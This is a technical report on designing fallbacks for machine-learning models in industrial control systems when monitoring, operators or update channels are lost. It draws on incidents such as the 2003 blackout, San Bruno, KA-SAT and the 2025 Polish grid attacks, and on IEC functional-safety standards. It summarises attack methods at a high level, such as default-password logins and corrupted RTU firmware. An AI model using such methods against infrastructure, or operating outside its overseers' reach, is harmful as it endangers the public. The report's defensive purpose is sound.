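# How machine-learning components in industrial control systems should fail when oversight is lost

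## Control systems, machine learning and the kinds of oversight that can be lost

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Power grids, waterworks, refineries and chemical plants depend on these systems. For most of their history, control systems followed fixed rules that engineers wrote. Machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data, now also forecast demand, sort alarms, recommend actions and, in a few plants, control the equipment directly.

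Oversight is the ability of people or independent systems to see what such a model is doing, to stop or correct it, and to update it. It depends on cables, radio links and staff rosters, all of which sometimes fail, and the model often keeps running when they do. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how the model and the equipment around it should behave when this happens. Engineers call this planned behaviour the fallback.

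### The layers of a control system

The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to operational technology (the industry's name for computing that acts on physical equipment). A sensor measures some physical property, say the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, which is the target, and works out a command. An actuator such as a valve or a motor carries the command out. The rule inside the controller is very often a PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative), which computes

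output = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

where e is the gap between set point and measurement and the three K's are constants that an engineer picks. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

Engineers use the Purdue model to number the layers of a plant from 0 to 5. Level 0 consists of sensors and actuators. Level 1 contains the local controllers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are rugged computers close to the equipment, and remote terminal units (RTUs) do a similar job at distant sites and report to a control centre. Level 2 contains the supervisory systems and the screens on which operators watch the process and change set points. A supervisory system for dispersed assets such as pipelines or a grid is called SCADA, and one for a single site is called a distributed control system.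 Level 3 contains systems that serve the whole site, including the archive of past measurements, and levels 4 and 5 are business networks.

The lower layers need little from the upper ones. In NIST's example of a SCADA system, the control centre polls field devices for data at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and sends new set points when needed. Between those exchanges, the local controller works alone. Many field devices, including protective relays, also have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the centre.

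The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Traditionally it had no connection to the rest of the control system, but NIST notes that some newer products combine the two.

### How much authority a model has

In a hypothetical waterworks, a tank with a capacity of 2,000 cubic metres contains 1,400 cubic metres of water. Pumps fill it at up to 600 cubic metres an hour, and customers draw between 200 and 500. Every 10 seconds, a machine-learning model writes set points for pump flow and chlorine dose. A conventional controller, meaning a fixed and analysable rule such as a PID loop, then drives the pumps and dosing equipment to meet them.

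A single bad flow value does little harm, since ten seconds at full flow adds less than 1.7 cubic metres. But if the error persists and keeps the pumps at 600 cubic metres per hour while demand is 200, the tank overflows in an hour and a half. If it keeps them off while demand is 500, the tank runs dry in 2 hours and 48 minutes. A wrong chlorine dose doesn't change the water level, so no level alarm will detect it.

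The same model could have less authority over the tank and only display a recommended flow on the operator's screen, so that nothing changes until a person enters the number. It could also have more authority and set the speed of the pump motor directly, with no fixed rule in between. In the arrangement above, the model's set points go to a conventional controller, which an engineer can program to clip any value outside a permitted range. Under direct control, someone would have to build a separate limiter to restrict the model's output.

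Language-model agents are hard to place on this scale. An agent is software that plans a series of steps and carries them out by calling other programs, so what it can do depends on which programs it can reach. An agent with an operator's login could write a flow set point, change an alarm limit or open a bypass valve. Its designer therefore has to bound everything the login permits, while the designer of the set-point model has only two numbers to bound.

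### What grids, waterworks and plants run today

Machine learning is usually used to advise operators, especially in power grids. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations at critical moments. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, offers a free trial of aLLarMa, a tool that answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms (EPRI, 2026).

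The California grid operator has gone further and put a set of cooperating language-model agents into production. They review requests to take generators and power lines out of service. The operator receives more than 700 new requests a day across much of the western United States. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the agents review more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The system is still advisory, as he describes it, because human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the software, so these are the seller's figures.

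In the water industry, machine-learning models are moving closer to direct control of equipment, mostly in trials and new products. The closest example to the tank above is a Water Research Foundation project to test machine-learning control of disinfectant dosing at full scale in a water reclamation plant, with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts among the investigators. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* announced it in August 2026 as a planned study. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes a commercial product that works alongside a plant's existing controls and keeps learning while it runs. Older examples of models controlling running equipment come from data-centre cooling.

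Direct control is rare, but Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses it. Several reinforcement-learning agents (models that learn by trial and error to improve a score) run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes the control as direct and autonomous. The supplier, Yokogawa, trained the agents in a simulator it had built of the plant, checked their reliability, and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. Both articles draw on the companies' own announcement, which is good evidence that the system runs but weak evidence of how it behaves when something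 breaks. A chemical plant had tried the same family of algorithm earlier.

No language model sends commands to pumps or breakers in these cases. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, which gives the vendor's view, describes agent architectures as autonomous coordinators that interact with business systems and define which critical decisions need a person's approval. Guidance that the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote with partner agencies from five countries puts predictive models mainly in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that operators should limit any active control by AI without a human in the loop.

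This ranking, with advice common, set-point writing emerging, direct control rare and commanding agents absent, is based on named cases and on what agencies describe as typical, not on a count. Companies also publicise their successes more readily than their quiet experiments, so the rarer roles may be more common than they appear. The trend seems clearer. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure and to leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time.

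### Three losses

A plant can lose oversight by losing the monitoring link, the operator or the update channel, and each loss leaves different things working.

The monitoring link is the communication path that carries measurements and alarms to a control room and commands back. When it fails, the local controllers, the relays and the safety instrumented system normally keep working. On 29 December 2025, an attack in Poland wrecked the RTUs at the grid connection points of at least 30 wind and solar farms. The grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection and control relays, so steady output there did not show that the equipment was still protected. CERT Polska's analysts judged that the attackers had enough access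 to have disrupted generation too.

The effect of a broken link depends on where the plant's learned model runs. If it runs on a computer beside the tank, it keeps writing set points every 10 seconds, but nobody outside can watch. If it runs in the control centre or in a supplier's cloud, the set points stop arriving, and the local controller typically keeps using the last one it received. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work at all. An owner who cuts that connection for security may also disable part of the controls.

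An operator may be absent, locked out, or too busy with other alarms to oversee the process. All the automatic layers still work, including the model, but anything that depends on a person is lost: manual operation, the response to alarms, and the judgement that a technically correct action is a bad idea on a particular day. A model that only gives advice has no effect because nobody reads its recommendations, while a model that writes set points continues as before. Even an attentive operator cannot approve 360 pairs of set points an hour, so overseeing the tank means watching its level and chlorine readings and stepping in when they look wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that where AI acts directly on the process, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

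Losing the update channel is the least noticeable of these failures at first. A model receives new weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), configuration, certificates or a recall through this channel. When it fails, the process keeps running, the screens stay correct, and operators can still take over by hand. Later, as demand grows or somebody replaces a pump, conditions move away from the model's training data and its accuracy drifts. The supplier may also discover a fault. It can still warn the site by phone but can't send the repair, so the site needs a local way to turn the model off. A model that keeps learning on site poses a further problem, because it continues to change after its makers have lost the means to correct it.

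### Loss of view, loss of control and false view

The monitoring link carries two kinds of traffic, and either can fail without the other. Security specialists have names for the results, and the names also apply when the cause is a storm or a broken sensor.

Loss of view means that operators cannot see the state of the process. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a sustained or permanent loss that may leave the process itself unaffected but requires someone to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. At the tank, the operator would have a blank screen but perhaps a working stop button. Loss of control means that operators cannot act. MITRE's definition (from a copy hosted on Hugging Face) covers a sustained state, or a runaway condition, in which no command gets through. The operator at the tank would have an accurate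 picture of the rising water but no way to stop the pumps.

American water utilities suffered both in July 2026, when attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of PLCs they had left exposed to the internet. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and some lost pressure or had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. The Polish farms had kept running through a similar loss. The FBI and EPA attribute the differences among the water utilities chiefly to whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

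A false view is worse than either, because nobody knows that anything is missing. The screen shows values, the values are wrong, and the process may be in a very different state. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that operators in this position may issue commands that themselves cause faults or catastrophic failures. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 70% while the pumps deliver 350 cubic metres an hour and demand is 500. The tank is losing 150 an hour and will be empty in a little over nine hours. Every display is calm, and every message arrives on time. The model takes its inputs from the same sensor, so it has no reason to raise the flow. (A PID loop on that sensor would do no better.)

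### Why a learned model changes an old problem

Even before machine learning, engineers had to decide what a remote pumping station should do if it lost its connection to the control room. They could do this because they could work out how the station would behave by itself. For example, if a tank is 5% full, a level the station may never have reached, anyone who knows the PID loop's three constants and the recent history of the error can still calculate the loop's output on paper.

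Nobody can tell how a neural network will behave by reading it. Its code is a series of multiplications and additions that looks much the same in a good model as in a dangerous one, and its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of weights. An engineer can run the model and observe its outputs, but only for the input values they think to try. Testing nearly every combination is feasible with two or three inputs, but twenty inputs at twenty levels each give about 10^26 combinations. Explanation tools may eventually help, though CISA and ASD's ACSC call their adequacy for industrial control an open question.

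The problem is worse when conditions fall outside the training data. Suppose a model learned from years in which demand stayed between 200 and 500, and then a burst main raises it to 900. The model still returns a flow and a chlorine dose in the usual format and to the usual number of decimals. Its training did not ensure sensible outputs at 900, and the outputs may give no sign that they are guesses. Some models also estimate their own uncertainty, but that estimate usually comes from the same data and can be wrong in the same places. *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides by Choi of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists extreme cases missing from a model's training data among the hurdles to using AI in grid operation.

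While someone is watching, a strange output at 900 is a nuisance, because the operator notices it, overrides it and reports a bug. But the events that take oversight away often also make conditions unusual. A storm can bring down the telephone line and flood the pumping station in the same hour. The Polish attackers struck during snowstorms and low temperatures. So a designer should not assume that a plant will be in a familiar state when its operators lose sight of it, and a model's good record on ordinary days is poor evidence of what it will do then.

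## What happened when automated plants lost their oversight

Conventional automation has lost oversight many times, and investigators have reconstructed a few of these losses almost minute by minute. Four cases are especially well documented: a blackout that grew out of a frozen alarm program in Ohio, a gas pipeline that burst in California, and two attacks that cut wind farms off from their operators. Investigators describe no learned model in the control loop in any of these cases. But the cases show how the layers around a model behave, and a plant relies on those layers when the model or its overseers are gone.

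### The 2003 blackout: alarms that stopped without an alarm

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, monitored its part of the grid through an energy management system, a grid operator's version of SCADA. Its operators relied on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once. Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event until the buffers overflowed, and the control room received no further alarms, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

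At first, almost everything except the alarm system kept working. The control system still collected valid measurements and passed them to neighbouring grid companies. An operator who knew about the fault could have checked the displays one by one, though slowly. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that the alarm system had failed, so nobody began checking them.

At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A backup server automatically took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed.

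The failing computers paged the IT staff, who began work without telling the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from the diagnostics that every process was running, and concluded that they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. An operator told them about the alarm failure at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. They discussed a cold restart of the whole system, which FirstEnergy and the supplier later agreed was the only fix. The operators decided against it because the grid already looked precarious and a restart would have temporarily left them with even less information about it.

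In the meantime three 345-kilovolt lines had failed, the last of them a minute before that conversation. All three had touched overgrown trees, one while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Protective relays disconnected each line, as they should, and each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Operators had to relieve those lines, but they believed their system was healthy. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, had telephoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant.

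The cascade began a few minutes after 16:00. It cut power to an area with about 50 million people, in some places for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. NERC wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", and the same is true of blaming the stalled alarm processor. The regional coordinator had working alarms but did not discover the first line failure until that evening. Working alarms at FirstEnergy would have given its operators about an hour to act, but they might not have used it well.

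### San Bruno: valves that opened when the power failed

On 9 September 2010, a crew from the utility PG&E was moving electrical circuits to temporary power supplies at Milpitas Terminal, which controls the gas pressure in pipelines that run up the San Francisco Peninsula. At 5:22 p.m. the pressure transmitters, which report pressure to the valve controllers, lost their 24-volt power. The valves that regulate the outgoing pressure then opened.

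The official explanation of why the valves opened changed during the investigation. The *Preliminary Report* (2010) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, describes a valve that lost its electronic signal and opened fully, as designed. The final report instead attributes the opening to a false low-pressure signal. The difference matters to a designer because the first account describes a deliberate fallback to "open", while in the second the controller treated a dead sensor's reading as a real measurement and nobody had chosen a fallback. If the set point is, say, 370 pounds per square inch and the reading drops to zero, the error e in the PID formula jumps from almost nothing to 370, and the loop drives the valve fully open.

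Someone could have predicted the result from the drawings, but nobody did. At 3:36 and again at 4:03, the technician at Milpitas called the control centre to ask about the work, including whether the valves on the incoming lines would fail closed. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company, the NTSB took those calls as evidence that no one had settled the matter in advance. The work permit stated that the terminal would not function normally but left out the required explanation. After the accident, an operator said that "it was a regular scheduled clearance, it wasn't supposed to affect anything."

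Operators in the control centre noticed the problem quickly. They received high-pressure alarms, and at 5:25 one of them told the crew at Milpitas that the valves had opened, which the crew had not realised. The operators took longer to understand the situation because the power failure had also made many of the terminal's other readings wrong. At 5:52 they lowered the pressure at stations upstream.

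By then a second set of valves had taken over. These monitor valves run on compressed gas and have their own local controls, so the electrical fault did not affect them. According to PG&E's *Submission of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2011), they began to close at their set point of 386 pounds per square inch, and the pressure peaked at about 392 before they brought it back to 386. The legal limit was 400. PG&E wrote the submission in its own defence, but its account is consistent with the cause the investigators identified.

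At 6:11 the pipeline burst anyway, in a residential street in San Bruno. The gas ignited, killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) attributes the accident to a badly welded section of pipe from 1956, which burst during the pressure rise, and to an inspection programme that should have found it. PG&E argued that a sound pipe would have held, which is probably right. The backup kept the pressure within a limit that was safe for the pipe described in the company's records, but the pipe in the ground was weaker.

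A bad default was only part of the problem at San Bruno. Having valves fail open is a defensible choice for a gas network. PG&E pointed out that an uncontrolled shutdown of the Peninsula system, which supplied hospitals among others, would have been a severe public safety risk. The stronger criticism is about preparation. The NTSB observed that the staff could have lowered the upstream pressure or locked the regulating valves in position before the crew began work on the wiring.

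PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The control centre's staff did not notice pressure falling at a station near the break until colleagues at another site alerted them. At 6:55 one operator told the dispatch centre that the transmission line was feeding the fire, while another agreed on the telephone that a smaller distribution line had broken. Two mechanics who had reported for duty on their own initiative eventually closed the nearest valves by hand. The NTSB called the delay excessive and concluded that it worsened the property damage. In its submission, more than two months before the NTSB adopted its report, PG&E had argued that the fire did most of its harm in the first minutes and that remote valves would not have stopped the gas sooner.

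### KA-SAT: turbines that ran for weeks without their service link

Early on 24 February 2022, attackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by Viasat, through a misconfigured remote-access device. From there they sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting key data in the modems' memory. According to Viasat's incident report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network.

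Some of those modems linked wind turbines to the service department of their manufacturer, Enercon. The outage affected 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to a company statement that Evwind reproduced. The turbines kept running in automatic mode because each has its own controls and regulates itself. Enercon's service staff could no longer reset a turbine remotely after a fault, so a team had to travel to the turbine. Grid operators could still reach the turbines and reduce their output if the grid required it. Euronews (2022) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, expected no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had redundant communications.

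Enercon, the manufacturer, could no longer monitor or reset thousands of turbines remotely, but grid operators could still control them. The loss was easy to notice because the data stopped arriving when the link failed. Enercon's statement dates the outage to the day of the attack.

By 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected only 677 wind farms, and 618 were still cut off. Over 95% of the turbines were back by 19 April, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). Technicians had to replace hardware inside the turbines or move wind farms to a mobile network. Viasat found that a factory reset would fully restore an affected modem. The easiest way to repair a modem was over the satellite link it had lost, and some modems did take an update that way. Where that was not enough, Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 new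 modems because that was faster.

Eight weeks is long enough for small faults to accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each turbine stops on a minor fault once in 50 days. 5,800 turbines would then have 116 stops a day. Technicians could normally clear these remotely, but without remote access they would have to visit each turbine. Losing supervision for a day would have almost no effect, but the effect over a season would depend on how many technicians Enercon could send out.

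Even so, continuing to run was the better default here. If the designers had set every turbine to stop when it lost its service link, the attackers could have taken up to 11 gigawatts off the grid within about an hour.

### Poland, December 2025: the same attacker, two outcomes

The 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms that lost contact with their grid companies on 29 December 2025 also kept generating. The substations where the farms connect to the grid are typically unmanned. At most sites, the attackers logged in to the remote terminal unit (RTU) with a default account and uploaded corrupted firmware that made it restart endlessly. The substations had a backup communication link, usually a mobile router, but it was no help once the RTU was destroyed. The attackers also gave other communication devices unreachable network addresses and new passwords to slow down the repair.

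At some sites, the intruders had changed settings on operator-screen computers on 8 December, three weeks before anything stopped. The intrusion that made the visible loss of contact possible had gone on quietly.

This case is reassuring partly because of its small scale. CERT Polska reports that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating. The attack therefore does not show what the loss of a more important group of plants would have done.

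Another attack the same morning became public only months later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the target, a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7:00 the attacker switched its PLCs to stop mode and set a password so that the staff could not switch them back. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. From about 7:30 the operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control logic from backups while the attacker was still inside the network. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

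Maintenance was under way that day, and the plant's owner assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The owner reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska's analysts suspected an attack because they knew about the wind farms. Their analysis took more than three months, partly because the factory resets that got the plant running again had also erased the controllers' logs.

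The attacker went from a wind farm's mobile router into the private network that the grid company uses to communicate with its sites, and from there to a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. A link built for oversight thus gave the attacker access to the equipment. The wind farms' stable behaviour that day is little evidence of what the same intruder could do once inside a controller.

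### What separated the harmless losses from the harmful ones

Broadly, the wind turbines and the Polish farms coped alone, while the equipment in Ohio and San Bruno did not. The heating plant and the San Bruno weld make this division less clear.

Wind turbines and the Ohio grid differed partly in where control happened. A wind turbine adjusts itself from its own sensors, so its remote operator supervises a control loop that works without them. On the Ohio grid, the operators were an important part of the loop. Relays could disconnect a line, but someone had to know that the line was out to decide how to relieve the others. When the operators lost their view of the grid, they also lost control of it, even though their commands would still have gone through.

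The visibility of the loss also mattered. At Enercon the data stopped, whereas at FirstEnergy the screens stayed lit, the charts kept scrolling and the absence of alarms looked the same as normal operation. But noticing a problem quickly does not by itself prevent an accident. Operators in PG&E's control centre knew within three minutes that pressure was too high, and the pipe still burst 46 minutes after that.

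The cases also give a fairly clear test for a backup: whether it shares the part that failed. FirstEnergy's second server failed because it inherited the stalled program, and the Polish farms' second link failed because it led to the same RTU. The two backups that worked were different in kind from what they backed up. The monitor valves at Milpitas needed no electricity from the failed supplies, and the German grid operators did not depend on the satellite.

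These four cases are evidence of how such incidents happen, but they can't show how often. Investigators write long reports about disasters and attacks, but not about a pumping station that loses its telephone line for a night without harm.

### How far the lessons carry over to learned models

Much of this still applies when a model sets the targets, because a power supply fails in the same way whatever computes the set point. A designer of the waterworks tank described earlier would still want an alarm that signals when the alarm system fails, a protective layer that doesn't share the model's sensors or power, and a site crew who know which way each valve will move, none of which requires understanding the model.

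The reassuring half of the record applies much less well to machine-learning components. Turbines ran for up to eight weeks without their service link, which was good news because people had good reason to expect them to run sensibly. Engineers had designed the controls to regulate a turbine on their own, and apart from wear, such a controller is the same on day 54 as on day 1. A learned model gives less assurance over eight weeks because it can become outdated or, if it keeps learning, change.

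San Bruno points to a second gap. Engineers can work out on paper how a dead sensor will affect a PID loop, but they would have to test a neural network on every combination of dead sensors and live readings, which is impractical for the reason given earlier. It is easier to keep dead readings away from the model by placing a fixed check in front of it that detects a failed sensor and hands control to a simpler controller. PG&E's controllers would have benefited from the same check.

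The third gap is in how faults appear to operators. FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped producing any output, and the failure still went unnoticed for an hour and a half. A learned alarm sorter could fail by producing a plausible list with the important alarm ranked low. The restart diagnostics in Ohio correctly showed that the processes were running but did not reveal the fault, and they would miss a faulty sorter in the same way. Only a test of the output would catch either fault, for instance sending a dummy alarm through at regular intervals to check that it appears at the top of an operator's screen.

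Recovery also differs for machine-learning components. The Polish operators could reload their control logic from backups because the logic was sound and the attacker had only stopped it. If the problem is in a model's weights, the backup contains it too. Reloading an old copy of a model that has been learning on site also discards whatever it has learned since, good or bad, so the plant restarts with a controller its operators may not have worked with for months.

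All of this is inferred from older equipment. Direct evidence would be an incident in which a learned model in a control loop misbehaved after its overseers could no longer monitor it, but public records are unreliable for counting such incidents. The owner of the Polish heating plant attributed the event there to a contractor, even though a turbine had stopped, controllers were locked and an intruder was on the network. If a model dosed slightly too much chlorine for a week while its link was down, it would leave fainter traces, and a worn pump or a drifting sensor would explain them equally well. Driverless cars are easier to observe, but the ones that stalled in public in San Francisco concern the separate question of overloaded operators. To get evidence about its own model, a plant will have to log the model's inputs and outputs locally, in storage that a factory reset does not erase.

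## Keep the safety function separate from the model: IEC 61508 practice

When the regulating valves at Milpitas Terminal lost electrical power, the monitor valves held the gas pressure near their set point because they did not need electricity. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives a procedure for deciding which hazards need a separate safety layer like this and how reliable it has to be. *Functional safety* (IEC 61511, 2016) adapts the procedure to process plants such as refineries.

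For a plant with a learned model, the procedure usually leads to a design in which the model runs the process and a conventional device that the model cannot influence stops the process at a fixed limit.

### From a hazard to a safety function

A safety function is a single protective task, such as "stop the chlorine pump when the concentration passes 4 milligrams per litre". Engineers often call the equipment that does this a trip. The waterworks from the first section, where a model writes set points for pump flow and chlorine dose, shows how a designer arrives at a safety function.

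The designer starts with a hazard analysis, which lists what can go wrong, how often and how badly. At the waterworks, the list would include too much or too little chlorine and an overflowing or empty tank. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the third edition's first part, also requires the designer to consider malicious and unauthorised actions, but leaves the security measures to standards such as IEC 62443. If the plant uses a learned model, the designer should go through the list twice, once with operators watching and once without, because in a single pass it is easy to assume that somebody will notice every problem.

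The next step is to work out how much risk reduction each hazard needs. Suppose the owner and regulator can accept one harmful overdose in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year, and the control system would cause one every ten years, or 0.1 a year, if nothing intervened. Dividing 0.1 by 0.0002 gives a required risk reduction of 500. IEC 61508 does not supply the tolerable rate, because that is a judgement about a particular plant and the people near it.

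The designer then allocates the reduction to specific measures. The preferred order is to design the hazard out, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Designing the hazard out might mean fitting a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose at any normal flow, which works whatever the model does. If the waterworks can't use such a pump, it could count on operators to catch nine out of ten overdoses when an alarm sounds, a tenfold reduction. The trip then has to supply the remaining factor of 50, so it may fail at most once in 50 demands, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02.

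IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | PFD, for functions needed at most once a year | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
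| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The chlorine trip needs SIL 1. The PFD of 0.00001 in the bottom row is also the lowest that IEC allows anyone to claim for a single safety system of any complexity, because IEC doubts that anyone can currently build a better one.

After the allocation, engineers specify the trip in detail, build it, install it, check it against the hazard analysis and maintain it until the plant closes. They also have to assess the effect of every later modification. Retraining the model should count as a modification even though the trip stays the same, because the factor of 500 depended on the old model's overdose rate and the retrained model may overdose more often.

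The procedure sets how reliably the trip must reach the safe state, but the designer still has to decide what that state is. The draft does not explicitly use the concept of "fail safe". Stopping the chlorine pump, for example, ends the overdose but eventually leaves too little chlorine.

### Random and systematic failures

For hardware, a PFD is more or less a measured quantity. Relays weld shut and sensors corrode at unpredictable moments, but manufacturers know roughly how many of these random failures occur per million hours. An engineer can calculate the PFD from those rates and the interval between proof tests, which reveal a trip that has failed unnoticed.

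Systematic failures come from mistakes in the design, manufacture or operating procedures, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. If someone enters 40 instead of 4 as the trip's limit, the trip won't stop any overdose between those values. A second trip with the same setting won't stop them either, just as FirstEnergy's backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state.

In general, nobody can calculate the probability of a systematic failure, and IEC concedes this in the draft. By convention, the standard instead lets a team claim the target figure for the safety function if it meets all the requirements for specifying, reviewing and testing its software. So "SIL 2 software" describes how people made the software, and its failure probability is a judgement based on long experience of software made that way.

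A learned model's errors are mostly systematic. Identical copies of a trained network with fixed weights normally give the same wrong output for the same input. Random hardware faults matter less, and some research has found deep networks fairly tolerant of bit errors in the chips that run them. Running the model on a more reliable computer therefore does little to make it safer.

The convention doesn't carry over easily to a learned model either, because the long experience behind it comes from software made in a different way. A reviewer of conventional software checks that the code matches its specification. With a learned model, training examples replace much of the specification, and the reviewer can't read the weights as they would read code.

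### The limited credit for an ordinary control system

Most learned models in plants will be part of the ordinary control system, which is not built to IEC 61508. Under IEC 61511, this is the basic process control system, and there are three limits on the risk-reduction credit a designer may give it.

If the ordinary control system acts as a protective layer, for instance by raising an alarm, the designer may credit it with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. If it can cause the hazard, the designer must assume that it does so at least 10^-5 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. If it did cause the hazard, the designer may count only one further protective layer inside the same control system, and only if that layer is independent of the part that failed.

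These limits are deliberately blunt. People retune, patch and add to an ordinary control system far more freely than a safety system, so last year's good record may come from a system that has since changed. This applies even more to a model retrained every few months. Even if a supplier shows that its dosing model made no serious error in a million simulated hours, the designer still has to assume an overdose about once a decade.

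*Functional safety* (2026), the complete set that IEC put on sale in February 2026, still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment. The limits cover any control system outside the safety standard, whatever technology it uses, so they apply to neural networks even though the standard was not written with them in mind.

### How the standards treat AI

The edition of IEC 61508 in force, which dates from 2010, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques. The table gives no recommendation on it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, meaning software that rearranges itself while running, gets the same marks. A team that uses a technique marked "not recommended" should record its reasons and agree them with its assessor, so engineers who cite the standard as a ban on AI overstate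 it. The AI entry concerns programs that use AI to correct faults, and it predates the spread of deep learning, so it offers little guidance on a model that controls a pump.

ISO and IEC published more specific guidance in January 2024 in a technical report, TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The main contribution of TR 5469 is a classification with two axes.

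One axis is the usage level, which describes where the AI sits relative to the safety function:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of the safety system while it runs. At A1 it can make the safety function's decisions automatically, and at A2 it can't, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system, with the same distinction about automatic decisions.
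- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designer has separated the two well enough and controlled the AI's behaviour.

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can assure the AI. They can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II also requires methods beyond those standards, and suitable ones are known. For class III, no suitable methods are known. Parts of the same neural network can belong to different classes. The code libraries that do its arithmetic may be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III.

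At usage levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for class III technology, and it allows a model to learn only during development. At level D, the ordinary concepts of risk reduction apply regardless of class, and the model may keep learning while it runs.

The waterworks model fits the report's example of level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, because it raises that rate whenever it overdoses. Being separate from the trip is therefore not enough to put it at level D. But if its weights are too opaque for class II, it cannot be used at level C either. A product such as RLTune, which keeps learning on site, has the same difficulty. The designer therefore has to show that level D applies. One reasonable approach is to size the trip for the highest overdose rate that the equipment could physically produce, so that the safety claim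 no longer depends on the model behaving well. An assessor might not accept this, as the report does not specify how much separation is sufficient.

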